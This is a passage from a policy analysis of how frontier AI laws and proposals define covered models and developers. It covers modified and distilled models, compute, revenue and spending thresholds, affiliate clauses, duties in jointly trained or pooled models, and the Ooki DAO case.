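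The bill would give an under secretary of commerce 180 days after enactment to set criteria for substantial modifications. As techniques change, an agency can adjust its criteria more easily than a legislature can amend a statute, but the agency would have to stay within the bill's definition. New York leaves more of the decision to companies. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a modification is big enough to require new disclosures. Developers know their models best, but they also have an interest in setting a high threshold.

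| Rule | When a modification counts | Treatment of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | It uses more than a third of the original's compute | The teacher's training does not count |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Someone fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for over $10 million | No separate rule |
| SB 53 (California) | The developer applies it to an earlier model | No separate rule |
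| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | As in SB 53 | Earlier rule repealed |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in SB 53, with criteria from the Commerce Department | No separate rule |
| Pistillo and Villalobos (proposal) | Fine-tuning exceeds 15 percent of the original's compute, at once or in total | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |

### The lineage as a regulated unit

The difficulties in both chains arise because rules compare each company's work with a threshold separately. A rule on the model lineage would instead compare the total, which companies could not reduce by dividing the work among themselves. But a regulator, or the last company in the chain, can calculate the total only if earlier companies kept records and passed them on. Cursor's launch post shows how easily that information can go missing, even for a prominent product.

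Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models, which she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's training compute, number of weights, data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they did not check that a model was registered, as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. This would give foreign developers a reason to register, and the government could stop the sale of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

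To make this a register of lineages, a drafter would add each model's parents, any teachers, and the compute used at each step. The entry for Composer 2 would then link to the one for Kimi K2.5. Registration would have to start well below the threshold for other duties. In the California example, a register that started at 10^26 operations would omit A's and B's models. The alternative is to have C report what it knows about its model's ancestors, which works only if A and B published their figures.

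Developers could also pass a short record along with the weights, listing the parent models, the total compute and the last company that took on a provider's duties. Each modifier would add its own compute. When the compute added since that last provider exceeded a third of the compute used for the provider's model, the current modifier would take on the duties and the count would restart. In the European chain, this would make the second and fourth companies providers, instead of none or all five. For a merged model, the record would have to list several parents, and the developer would have to count the compute of any shared ancestor only once.

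Lawmakers also have to decide which duties pass from the original developer to whoever modifies the model. SB 1047 left much of the responsibility with the original developer, which had to test for risks from modifications that others might make. That developer usually has the most money and expertise, and it chose to release the weights. But it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behavior. The modifier knows what it changed and can decide not to release the result, so it is the better choice for duties about a large modification. The original developer can still be responsible for testing the model it published.

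If a company hides a model's parent, a regulator can check whether the model's outputs resemble those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test for this. The test identifies two models as related only when they resemble each other more than unrelated models normally would. The regulator can reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence and false negatives by comparing more outputs.

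More data cannot remove every error, because the test assumes that related models behave alike and unrelated ones do not. Independently developed models can be very similar, for instance if they were trained on much of the same data. The test can also miss a descendant that has been extensively modified, which is the kind of model a rule like the EU's is meant to find. A match also does not show how much compute the modifier added.

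Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose a regulator tests 100,000 models for descent from one parent model, and 1,000 are real descendants. If the test finds 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 900 real descendants and 990 unrelated models. A match is a good reason to ask a developer for training records, but weak evidence for a penalty.

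The number of open-weight models also limits what a lineage rule can require. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most come from people who make small changes and could not trace a model's full ancestry. Pistillo and Villalobos expect their 15 percent test to exempt these users, because 15 percent of the compute for a 10^26-operation model costs about $15 million. That reasoning holds only when the original model is very large. A third of a small model's compute can cost a few thousand dollars, so a relative test also needs a minimum amount of compute. A minimum of 10^24 operations, or about $700,000 at Erben and colleagues' price, would exempt nearly all hobbyists and researchers but none of the companies in the two chains.

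## Decide which firms are covered and where a firm ends

Every rule on modified models has to define where one model ends and another begins. A rule that covers firms rather than models can avoid much of this problem, because a developer owes the same duties however it divides its work into models. The drafter instead has to decide how large a firm must be to be covered and which related companies count as part of it.

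### The case for regulating large developers

Under entity-based regulation, a characteristic of the company, such as its spending, triggers the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend this approach for frontier AI and compare it with US bank regulation. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. Drug law applies mainly to individual products, because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because its developer has to keep watching for new attacks and faults.

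Proponents of regulating firms rather than individual models mainly argue that some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. Or the developer might fail to screen new employees, one of whom then sabotages its safety systems. A rule on how developers test their models would not address either failure.

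Other risks come from combinations of models. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the two together could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. They raise a similar concern about systems in which hundreds of small models work in parallel, each trained with too little compute to reach a threshold.

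Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a firm-based law would not need to define a "new model." A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify which changes make a model new, and developers change their models and the surrounding software constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the firm report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, the firm would disclose major decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product feature.

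Someone still has to interpret "substantial," so part of the line-drawing problem remains. But a mistake does less harm under this proposal, because it delays a disclosure until the next regular report rather than putting a system outside the law entirely, as can happen under a model-based trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must be aimed at general-purpose models with abilities comparable to human cognition, which leaves out a company that spends heavily on fraud detection, for example. Because plans count, the duty can begin before a big training run does. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, and they expect a spending figure to need updating less often than a compute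 threshold.

### Two objections to a firm-based trigger

A company might divide its research budget among several legal entities so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and agencies have long dealt with such arrangements. In some cases courts can "pierce the veil" and hold a company's owners responsible for its obligations, labor law can treat several connected companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be easy to spot.

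This reply works for parents and subsidiaries, though a statute should not leave the matter to the courts. The sample trigger has no clause on affiliates, so if it were read literally, three subsidiaries spending $500 million each would all fall outside it. With a written clause, companies would know in advance what counts, whereas courts usually consider piercing the corporate veil only after something has gone wrong.

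The reply does not help with independent companies that each do part of the work. The 70 or more participants in Covenant-72B had no common owner, and companies that modify one another's published models don't have one either. These companies really are separate, so a court has no sham to look through.

The other objection is that small firms may build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a firm-based rule might then be inadequate, but argue that it would be necessary because the largest developers would still pose their own risks. They say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They mention strict limits on the possession of powerful models, which they think would threaten personal liberty, and large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

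That is a good defense of a firm-based rule, but the rule still leaves a gap, which may be wider than it sounds. At the price Erben and colleagues estimated, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross California's threshold with a tenth of the spending in the sample trigger. A company that put almost $1 billion into a single run could perform nearly three times as many operations as Grok 4 required. Few companies could come close to this, because they also have to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs. Still, a developer could be well below the spending threshold and not far behind the frontier. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from the law the state enacted, includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

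### How current laws combine the firm with the model

No US state has adopted a purely firm-based trigger for frontier AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer's size then determines how much it has to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which it calls "large frontier developers," to publish a safety framework. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and the increase was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Another change removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's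 technology department now recommends changes to the definition in an annual report, and they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

New York uses the same two numbers in the amended RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, along with Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

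The Illinois governor signed a third law with these thresholds on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the law, like New York's, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that many of the main duties begin only in 2028. A developer that knows its status in California will usually know it in the other two states.

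The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, keeps the 10^26 threshold but puts more weight on spending. It has three tiers, and developers in a higher tier also owe the duties of the tiers below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. They must publish a report when they deploy such a model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
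- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. They must publish a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. They must give a licensed verification organization continuing access to their records and assessments.

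Both tests include affiliates. A total of $1 billion over three years averages $333 million a year, so the bill's "large" tier starts at a third of the annual rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. The longer period makes it harder for a company to leave the tier by moving a purchase from December to January. But the company has to repeat the calculation on the first day of every month, so its duties can change mid-year.

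The U.S. House bill would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The under secretary would review them at least every two years, considering advances in efficiency and changes in the cost of training. Raising a compute threshold makes sense when training runs above it become routine and the additional models it covers are harmless. But better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Under the bill, the agency would have to ask Congress to amend the law to do that. A drafter who fears that an agency will keep expanding its reach could allow reductions down to a fixed minimum.

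The bill was still before Congress in October 2026. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Its passage would also affect the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports, and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such statutes.

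Anthropic (2026) proposes another combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Model test | Firm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 10^26 operations | For heavier duties, revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
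| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois law | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | More than 10^26 operations | For heavier duties, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months, with a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |
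| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | More than 10^25 operations | For any duties, AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Proposal | None | For any duties, AI research spending above $1 billion a year |

### Revenue, total spending and compute spending

Revenue is the easiest of these measures to verify, because companies already report it to tax authorities and auditors. It is also a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply. But a revenue test would miss a new company that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model for its own use long before it had customers.

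How a law treats such a laboratory depends on whether firms must meet both the revenue and spending tests or only one. Suppose the laboratory spends $3 billion on AI over three years and earns nothing. Anthropic's framework requires only one test, so it would cover the laboratory if spending exceeded $1 billion in a year. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so the laboratory would remain in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a framework, hire an auditor or report catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan think model-based rules handle the risks of internal use badly, and a company without a product is especially likely to use its models only internally.

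A revenue test based on the previous calendar year also takes effect late. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes "large" under SB 53 only in January 2028. SB 53 counts revenue from every source, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would be a large developer because of its grocery sales. Anthropic's version counts only AI revenue, which avoids this result but makes it necessary to decide what counts as AI revenue. A social network that uses AI to choose which ads people see could classify nearly all its income as AI revenue, or almost none of it.

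Total spending on AI research and development tracks frontier work more closely, since a company has to keep paying for chips, data and researchers to stay at the frontier. But it misses developers that get a powerful model cheaply, for example by distilling someone else's or by training an open-weight model further. The total also depends on how a company divides its costs. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A company that uses the same chips to train models and serve customers would have to decide how much of their cost to count, and would have a reason to assign more of it to serving customers.

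The period over which spending is counted matters most when a company buys equipment. Suppose a developer spends $1.5 billion on chips in January 2027, uses them only for training, and spends another $200 million a year on its research. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, it is covered in 2027 and, because the previous year counts, in 2028. In 2029 it is no longer covered, although it is still training on the same chips. Under the FRONTIER Act's spending test, it stays above $1 billion until early 2030. A law could instead spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used, but then this developer might never reach $1 billion in any one year.

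Ball and Ramakrishnan would also allow a trigger based only on spending on compute. A regulator could check that figure against invoices from datacenter companies, which is easier than checking salaries and research overheads. The test misses a company that uses chips it bought years ago or borrowed from a partner, and one that spends its money on researchers who find ways to train with less compute. It also weakens as prices fall, because a company can do twice as much training for the same money if the price of computing halves. Counting a company's total operations per year would solve that problem, but the count would include many small experiments and need the definitions that a spending test is meant to avoid.

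The number of users is a less common measure. Ball's draft statute sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and added up across affiliates. This is a good indication of how many people a faulty system would affect, but it misses developers that use their models internally. It also misses developers whose published weights run on other people's computers, because the statute counts only people who use the developer's own system.

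Research spending is the best of these measures for early notice of frontier development, provided that it covers several years and includes compute supplied by partners. Revenue works better as an alternative way to qualify for coverage than as an extra condition. If meeting either threshold is enough, the law covers laboratories with no product as well as established companies that have moved their research costs elsewhere.

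### Who counts as an affiliate

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries" (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. If a holding company owns a laboratory and a search engine, the search engine's revenue counts toward the laboratory's total, however many companies are between them.

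The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate is narrower, probably by accident. It covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary," or that is controlled by, or shares a controller with, the other entity through that intermediary. The bill does not mention direct control, so, read literally, a parent that owns a laboratory outright, with no company in between, is not its affiliate.

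This could change a laboratory's tier. Suppose a parent with $20 billion in revenue over three years directly owns a laboratory that earned $30 million and spent $2 billion on AI. The laboratory is a large frontier developer if the parent's revenue counts, but otherwise it is below the $50 million floor and stays in the lowest tier. The definition would apply if the parent placed a holding company between itself and the laboratory, which is strange because the clause ought to catch the simplest kind of ownership. It is less clear how the definition treats two laboratories with the same direct owner, because a court might or might not regard that owner as the intermediary.

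A court could decide that Congress must have meant to include direct control, but a developer facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would argue for the literal reading. The July text contains other slips, such as references to lettered subsections in the list of definitions, whose items are numbered. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would solve most of the problem.

All four legal texts also share a gap: they count affiliates only when measuring the size of the firm, and none expressly adds the affiliates' training compute together. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues training it with another 6 × 10^25. SB 53 adds the two companies' revenue, but each company used fewer than 10^26 operations, so each could deny being a frontier developer. California could argue that the parent trained the model through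 its subsidiaries, but it should not need to, because a drafter can apply the affiliate clause to compute as well as money.

**Minority stakes.** Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines "control," which financial regulators have defined in more detail. Control ordinarily means the power to direct a company's decisions, which normally comes with a majority of the votes. Large technology companies often hold smaller stakes in AI developers. For example, Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and both investors also supply computing.

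Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of a young laboratory, provides all its chips and resells its models, while the founders keep most of the votes. The cloud company is probably not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count toward the laboratory's total. A state might try to show that the laboratory depends on the cloud company so heavily that the company controls it in practice, but the outcome would be hard to predict and control would be slow to prove. The problem matters most in the first few years, because a successful laboratory's own revenue soon exceeds $500 million.

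Counting the revenue of every investor with more than a small stake would go too far. A startup with ten employees would become a large developer if a technology giant bought 5 percent of it. A special rule is more reasonable for joint ventures. If two large companies each own half of a laboratory, neither can make decisions without the other's consent, so both might deny having control. The law can state that joint control counts as control by each owner.

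**Cloud partnerships.** A spending test handles cloud partnerships better than a test based on voting control because it can count the resources that go into a model. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred." A laboratory that gives a cloud company $800 million in shares in exchange for computing has arguably paid $800 million. But if the cloud company contributes the chips to a joint project without charging for them, the laboratory may have incurred no cost. The law could require a developer to count all computing that others supply for its models, valued at the market price. This would also cover discounts, which partners could otherwise use to lower the total.

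New York could also use its clause on groups acting in concert. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the definition, which includes joint ventures as well. A cloud company and a laboratory that plan and train a model together could fit it without either controlling the other. An ordinary rental contract presumably would not count, since otherwise every datacenter company would form a group with each of its customers. The act does not say how much cooperation is enough, so a cloud company that helps a customer design a training run has reason to be careful.

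### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

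David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he questioned whether that threshold still marked the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups.

Sacks is right about the compute threshold taken alone, because many startups can afford the roughly $7 million that a training run of 10^25 operations costs. But under the June framework, a startup that trained such a model would have no obligations unless it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. This second condition would exclude nearly every company that people usually call a startup. A bill that dropped it would deserve Sacks's criticism.

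With the firm test as a second condition, a low compute threshold would cover more of the large developers' small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, while exempting small companies. The combination would still not cover a dangerous model from a company with, say, $300 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending.

The revenue and spending figures also need updating over time. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation and would have an agency review the criteria every year. Anthropic has already changed its view of the right number. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested annual revenue of around $100 million as one possible cutoff.

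According to the framework, a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Testing by the government or an independent evaluator would reduce that incentive, but someone would first have to decide which companies must submit their models, and that decision needs its own trigger.

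Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's limits on state law. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly on blocking a model in an emergency, but also wanted protection against abuse of the blocking power.

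### Thresholds or case-by-case designation

A government can also designate individual models or companies. This can cover cases the government did not foresee when setting thresholds, but a company cannot tell in advance whether it will be designated. The rules for making and challenging designations therefore matter as much as the power to designate.

The EU's AI Act combines the two methods. Besides applying the compute threshold, the European Commission can designate models below it, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once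 six months have passed since the decision.

These criteria give providers some idea of whether their models might be designated. They also let the Commission cover a distilled model whose own training took little compute, or a powerful model from a company too small to meet any of the American firm tests, though designation takes time.

The US Commerce Department acted much faster and with far less procedure in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), it used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. The department did not use a compute or revenue threshold to decide which models the order covered. Lawfare describes the wider result as a licensing system in practice, although the administration's executive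 order on AI that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The episode is evidence that a government can stop a model quickly when it has only one company to deal with. It also shows a risk of using a power that lawmakers designed for something else, because other developers had no list of criteria they could use to work out whether their models were next. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue afterward, but he calls the way it did so here "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it damaged relations with US allies. He would prefer a formal mechanism that companies could quickly challenge in court.

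Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

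But this power applies only to frontier models, so the secretary could not use it against a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold. The EU can designate such a model, which brings additional duties but does not by itself take the model off the market. An American law could adopt the European approach and let the agency designate a model or developer below the thresholds, using published criteria, with a right to a prompt hearing and an expiry date. The agency could then regulate the laboratory with no revenue, or the one whose main investor holds just under half the votes, without lowering the thresholds for everyone else.

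## Assign duties when several parties train one model

An affiliate clause works only for companies with a common owner. Independent organizations also train models together, and a law has to specify which of them must comply, because otherwise each can leave compliance to the others. A drafter can compare the parties by asking who chose to train the model, who controls its weights, who can stop the run and who can test the result. All four answers are the same when a firm trains its own model in its own datacenter, but they differ when several parties share the work.

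| Arrangement | Who chose to train | Who controls the weights | Who can stop the run | Who can test the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm rents compute from a cloud provider | The firm | The firm, on the provider's machines | The firm or the provider | The firm |
| A client commissions training from a contractor | The client | The contractor until delivery, then the client | The contractor, or the client if the contract allows it | The contractor first, then the client |
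| A research consortium trains a model | The members, often through a coordinator | Whichever members the agreement names | The coordinator, or a member whose computers are essential | Any member with a copy |
| A pooled internet network trains a model | Whoever publishes the training plan | Often every contributor | The coordinators, if they run the central software | Anyone with a full copy |

### Start from the decision to train

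The ability to stop a training run is a poor basis for assigning the main duties. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's chips, but it did not plan the training and usually does not know what the chips are computing. The local electricity company could also stop the run. Being able to stop a run does justify a narrower duty to cut off a customer when a court or regulator orders it, in addition to any duty to check who the customer is.

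The ability to test the model is no better a basis for assigning duties. During most of the run there is no finished model to test, and once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can test them. However, the duty-holder must be able to give testers access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or the source code. No single participant could provide that access in a network like Pluralis's, where each participant has only some of the model's layers.

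Control of the weights is a stronger candidate, because whoever controls them can protect the model, retrain it or decide not to release it. The European Commission suggests that, when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's interface without holding the weights, control of the weights may help to show whether the customer or the provider modified the model. But a duty to give notice of a training run has to begin before the trained weights exist, and after a pooled run dozens of parties may hold identical copies.

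The best way to identify the main duty-holder is by the decision to train. Whoever makes that decision does so before the run begins, usually sets the budget and can change the plan. A law could place the main duties on whoever decides to go ahead with the training and approves the data, model size and compute. A foundation that pays for a project would qualify only if it also approves the plan. If another party holds the weights, that party should have the duty to secure them, since the main duty-holder cannot guard a computer it does not control.

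### Commissioned models and consortia in the EU

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, which develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a client that has a contractor develop a model and then puts it on the market is the provider. Under the same guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to a site someone else runs remains the provider, and the site's owner does not become one.

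Suppose a medical company hires a contractor to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The medical company has to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, although all the engineers who understand the model work for the contractor. It therefore needs a contract that gives it the right to see the compute records, test the model and take part in security decisions. A law could help smaller clients by requiring contractors to grant these rights, whatever the contract says.

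If several people or organizations develop a model for a consortium that then puts it on the market, the Commission usually considers the coordinator to be the provider. But it decides case by case, and the consortium itself may be the provider instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the decision depends on the facts and the contracts.

Assigning the duties to the coordinator works well if the coordinator directs the training. But in some research projects the coordinator mainly handles the grant paperwork, while a supercomputing center and two universities make the technical decisions. That coordinator could not stop the run or explain the test results. A drafter can avoid this problem by having the members name a lead party before training starts and letting the regulator reject one that lacks authority over the plan or access to the weights.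 If the members name nobody, every member that approved the plan could be responsible for all the duties, which would give most consortia a good reason to choose a lead.

A consortium that never puts its model on the market has no provider. But the Commission counts a model as on the market even if a company uses it only internally, provided that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

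### Developers that exclude the EU market

A developer outside the EU may supply a model to another non-EU company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is. The developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way," including use inside other companies' products. If it has, the company selling the product becomes the model's provider.

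The main strength of this rule is that it always leaves someone responsible. But that company may have had no part in the training, and it would have to document a process it never saw and summarize data it may be unable to obtain. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company would also have to assess the risks. Many companies would probably choose another model instead, so the rule may do more to block excluded models than to get them tested.

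The exclusion applies to models that the developer first supplies outside the EU. Uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as putting them on the market, so a developer that did this while announcing that Europeans must not use the model would have a weak claim to the exclusion. The guidelines do not explain what makes an exclusion clear enough, or whether it still applies if the developer knows that customers are ignoring it.

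### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, regardless of who sells it. The word "initiated" makes the law apply once a training run has begun, even if the developer never releases the model. The word may also cover someone who starts a run that others carry out, though a court could read it as referring only to unfinished training.

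On the broad reading, both the client and the contractor in a commissioned project could be frontier developers, because the client initiated the training and the contractor carried it out. But under SB 53, that status also depends on how much computing power each person used or intends to use, and the client could argue that only the contractor used any.

That argument matters because the heavier duties depend on revenue. Suppose a client with $2 billion in annual revenue hires an unrelated contractor with $100 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If only the contractor is a frontier developer, nobody has to publish a safety framework, because the contractor is below the $500 million threshold and the client's revenue does not count. Under the EU's approach, the client would be responsible if it put the model on the market. California could get a similar result by stating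 that computing done on a person's behalf counts as computing that person uses.

The same change would help with pooled runs. If 100 contributors each perform 2 × 10^24 operations, training the model takes 2 × 10^26 in total, but each contributor has used only 2 percent of the threshold. The coordinator initiated the training and may have used almost no computing of its own. New York's clause on groups acting in concert could be used to count the whole pool, but SB 53's definitions include no similar clause.

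SB 53 could also let strangers obtain a model before its developer has to publish a report. The report is due when the developer deploys the model, and giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. This exception makes sense for a contractor or an outside tester, but in an open pool anyone with suitable chips could join, receive a working copy and keep it. A drafter could close the gap by treating a model as released once strangers can get the weights by joining the run.

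### One lead party, joint liability or divided duties

Suppose 70 contributors and a coordinator train a model above the threshold, nobody reports the run, and the penalty is $700,000.

If the law makes the coordinator the lead party, the coordinator owes the whole $700,000 and the contributors owe nothing, so a small contributor can join without hiring a lawyer. The regulator has one party to deal with, but it may collect little if the coordinator is a new company with no assets. The law can reduce this risk by requiring the lead party to have insurance or other funds before a large run begins.

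Under joint and several liability, the regulator can demand the full amount from any participant. This makes the regulator more likely to get paid and gives participants a reason to check one another. But a contributor that supplied one server for a week could receive a bill for $700,000, when an equal share would be just under $10,000. It could try to recover the rest from the other participants, who may be anonymous or live abroad. Small contributors would probably leave first, because they have the most to lose and are the least able to check others, and the pool would then consist of companies that can afford the risk and people the regulator cannot find.

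A law can also divide the duties by function. The coordinator reports the run and has the model tested, each contributor keeps records of its own computing and stops when the coordinator or regulator tells it to, and whoever stores the final weights protects them. A contributor is then liable only for its own failures. However, some duties cannot be divided. If one party tests for knowledge of biology and another for hacking ability, each can do its part properly while nobody considers whether the whole model is safe to release.

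The best arrangement gives one lead party every duty that concerns the whole model and gives the other parties a few simple duties. Joint liability is a useful fallback for parties that approved a large training run without naming a lead, but it should not extend to those that only supplied chips.

### Candidates in a network without an owner

In a pooled network, people who write general training software should owe duties only if they also start or administer a run, or knowingly help someone break the law. They are often the easiest of the possible duty-holders to find, but they may not know who uses their software, and they cannot stop a run on other people's computers. Publishing DiLoCo did not make Google DeepMind's researchers responsible for every later project that used it.

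If a network has coordinators, they are the best candidates for these duties. They publish the training plan and often run the software that selects contributions, as Covenant AI did. Kryś and colleagues describe a possible future design without coordinators, in which computers join without approval, check one another's work and reorganize when some drop out. Such a network would have no obvious party to hold accountable and no off switch. Someone would still have to choose the first version of the model and the data, and that person would have initiated the training even if nobody could stop it later.

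Publishing the finished weights is a separate decision, so whoever makes it can reasonably owe duties about release, including ensuring that someone has tested the model. A site that hosts the files can remove a copy but cannot test every model that users upload, so a duty to take down specific models on a regulator's order suits it better.

Duties are hardest to assign to token holders. Some networks issue digital tokens that let their owners vote on what the network does. An organization run this way is called a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), and US courts have begun to decide who is responsible for one.

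### What happened to Ooki DAO

The company bZeroX ran a platform where people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 its two founders transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, which continued the business. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, alleged that they did so because they believed regulators could not reach a DAO. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and the founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO for operating without registration or customer checks.

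Ooki DAO had no address, so the CFTC posted the court papers in its online forum and help chat box. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC’s Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains that this was enough because the CFTC was suing the organization and did not have to notify every token holder. Industry groups objected that the DAO was a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejected this argument, "at least in this specific case." The founders had passed their administrator keys to the token holders, who could vote to change the software, suspend trading or move users' funds.

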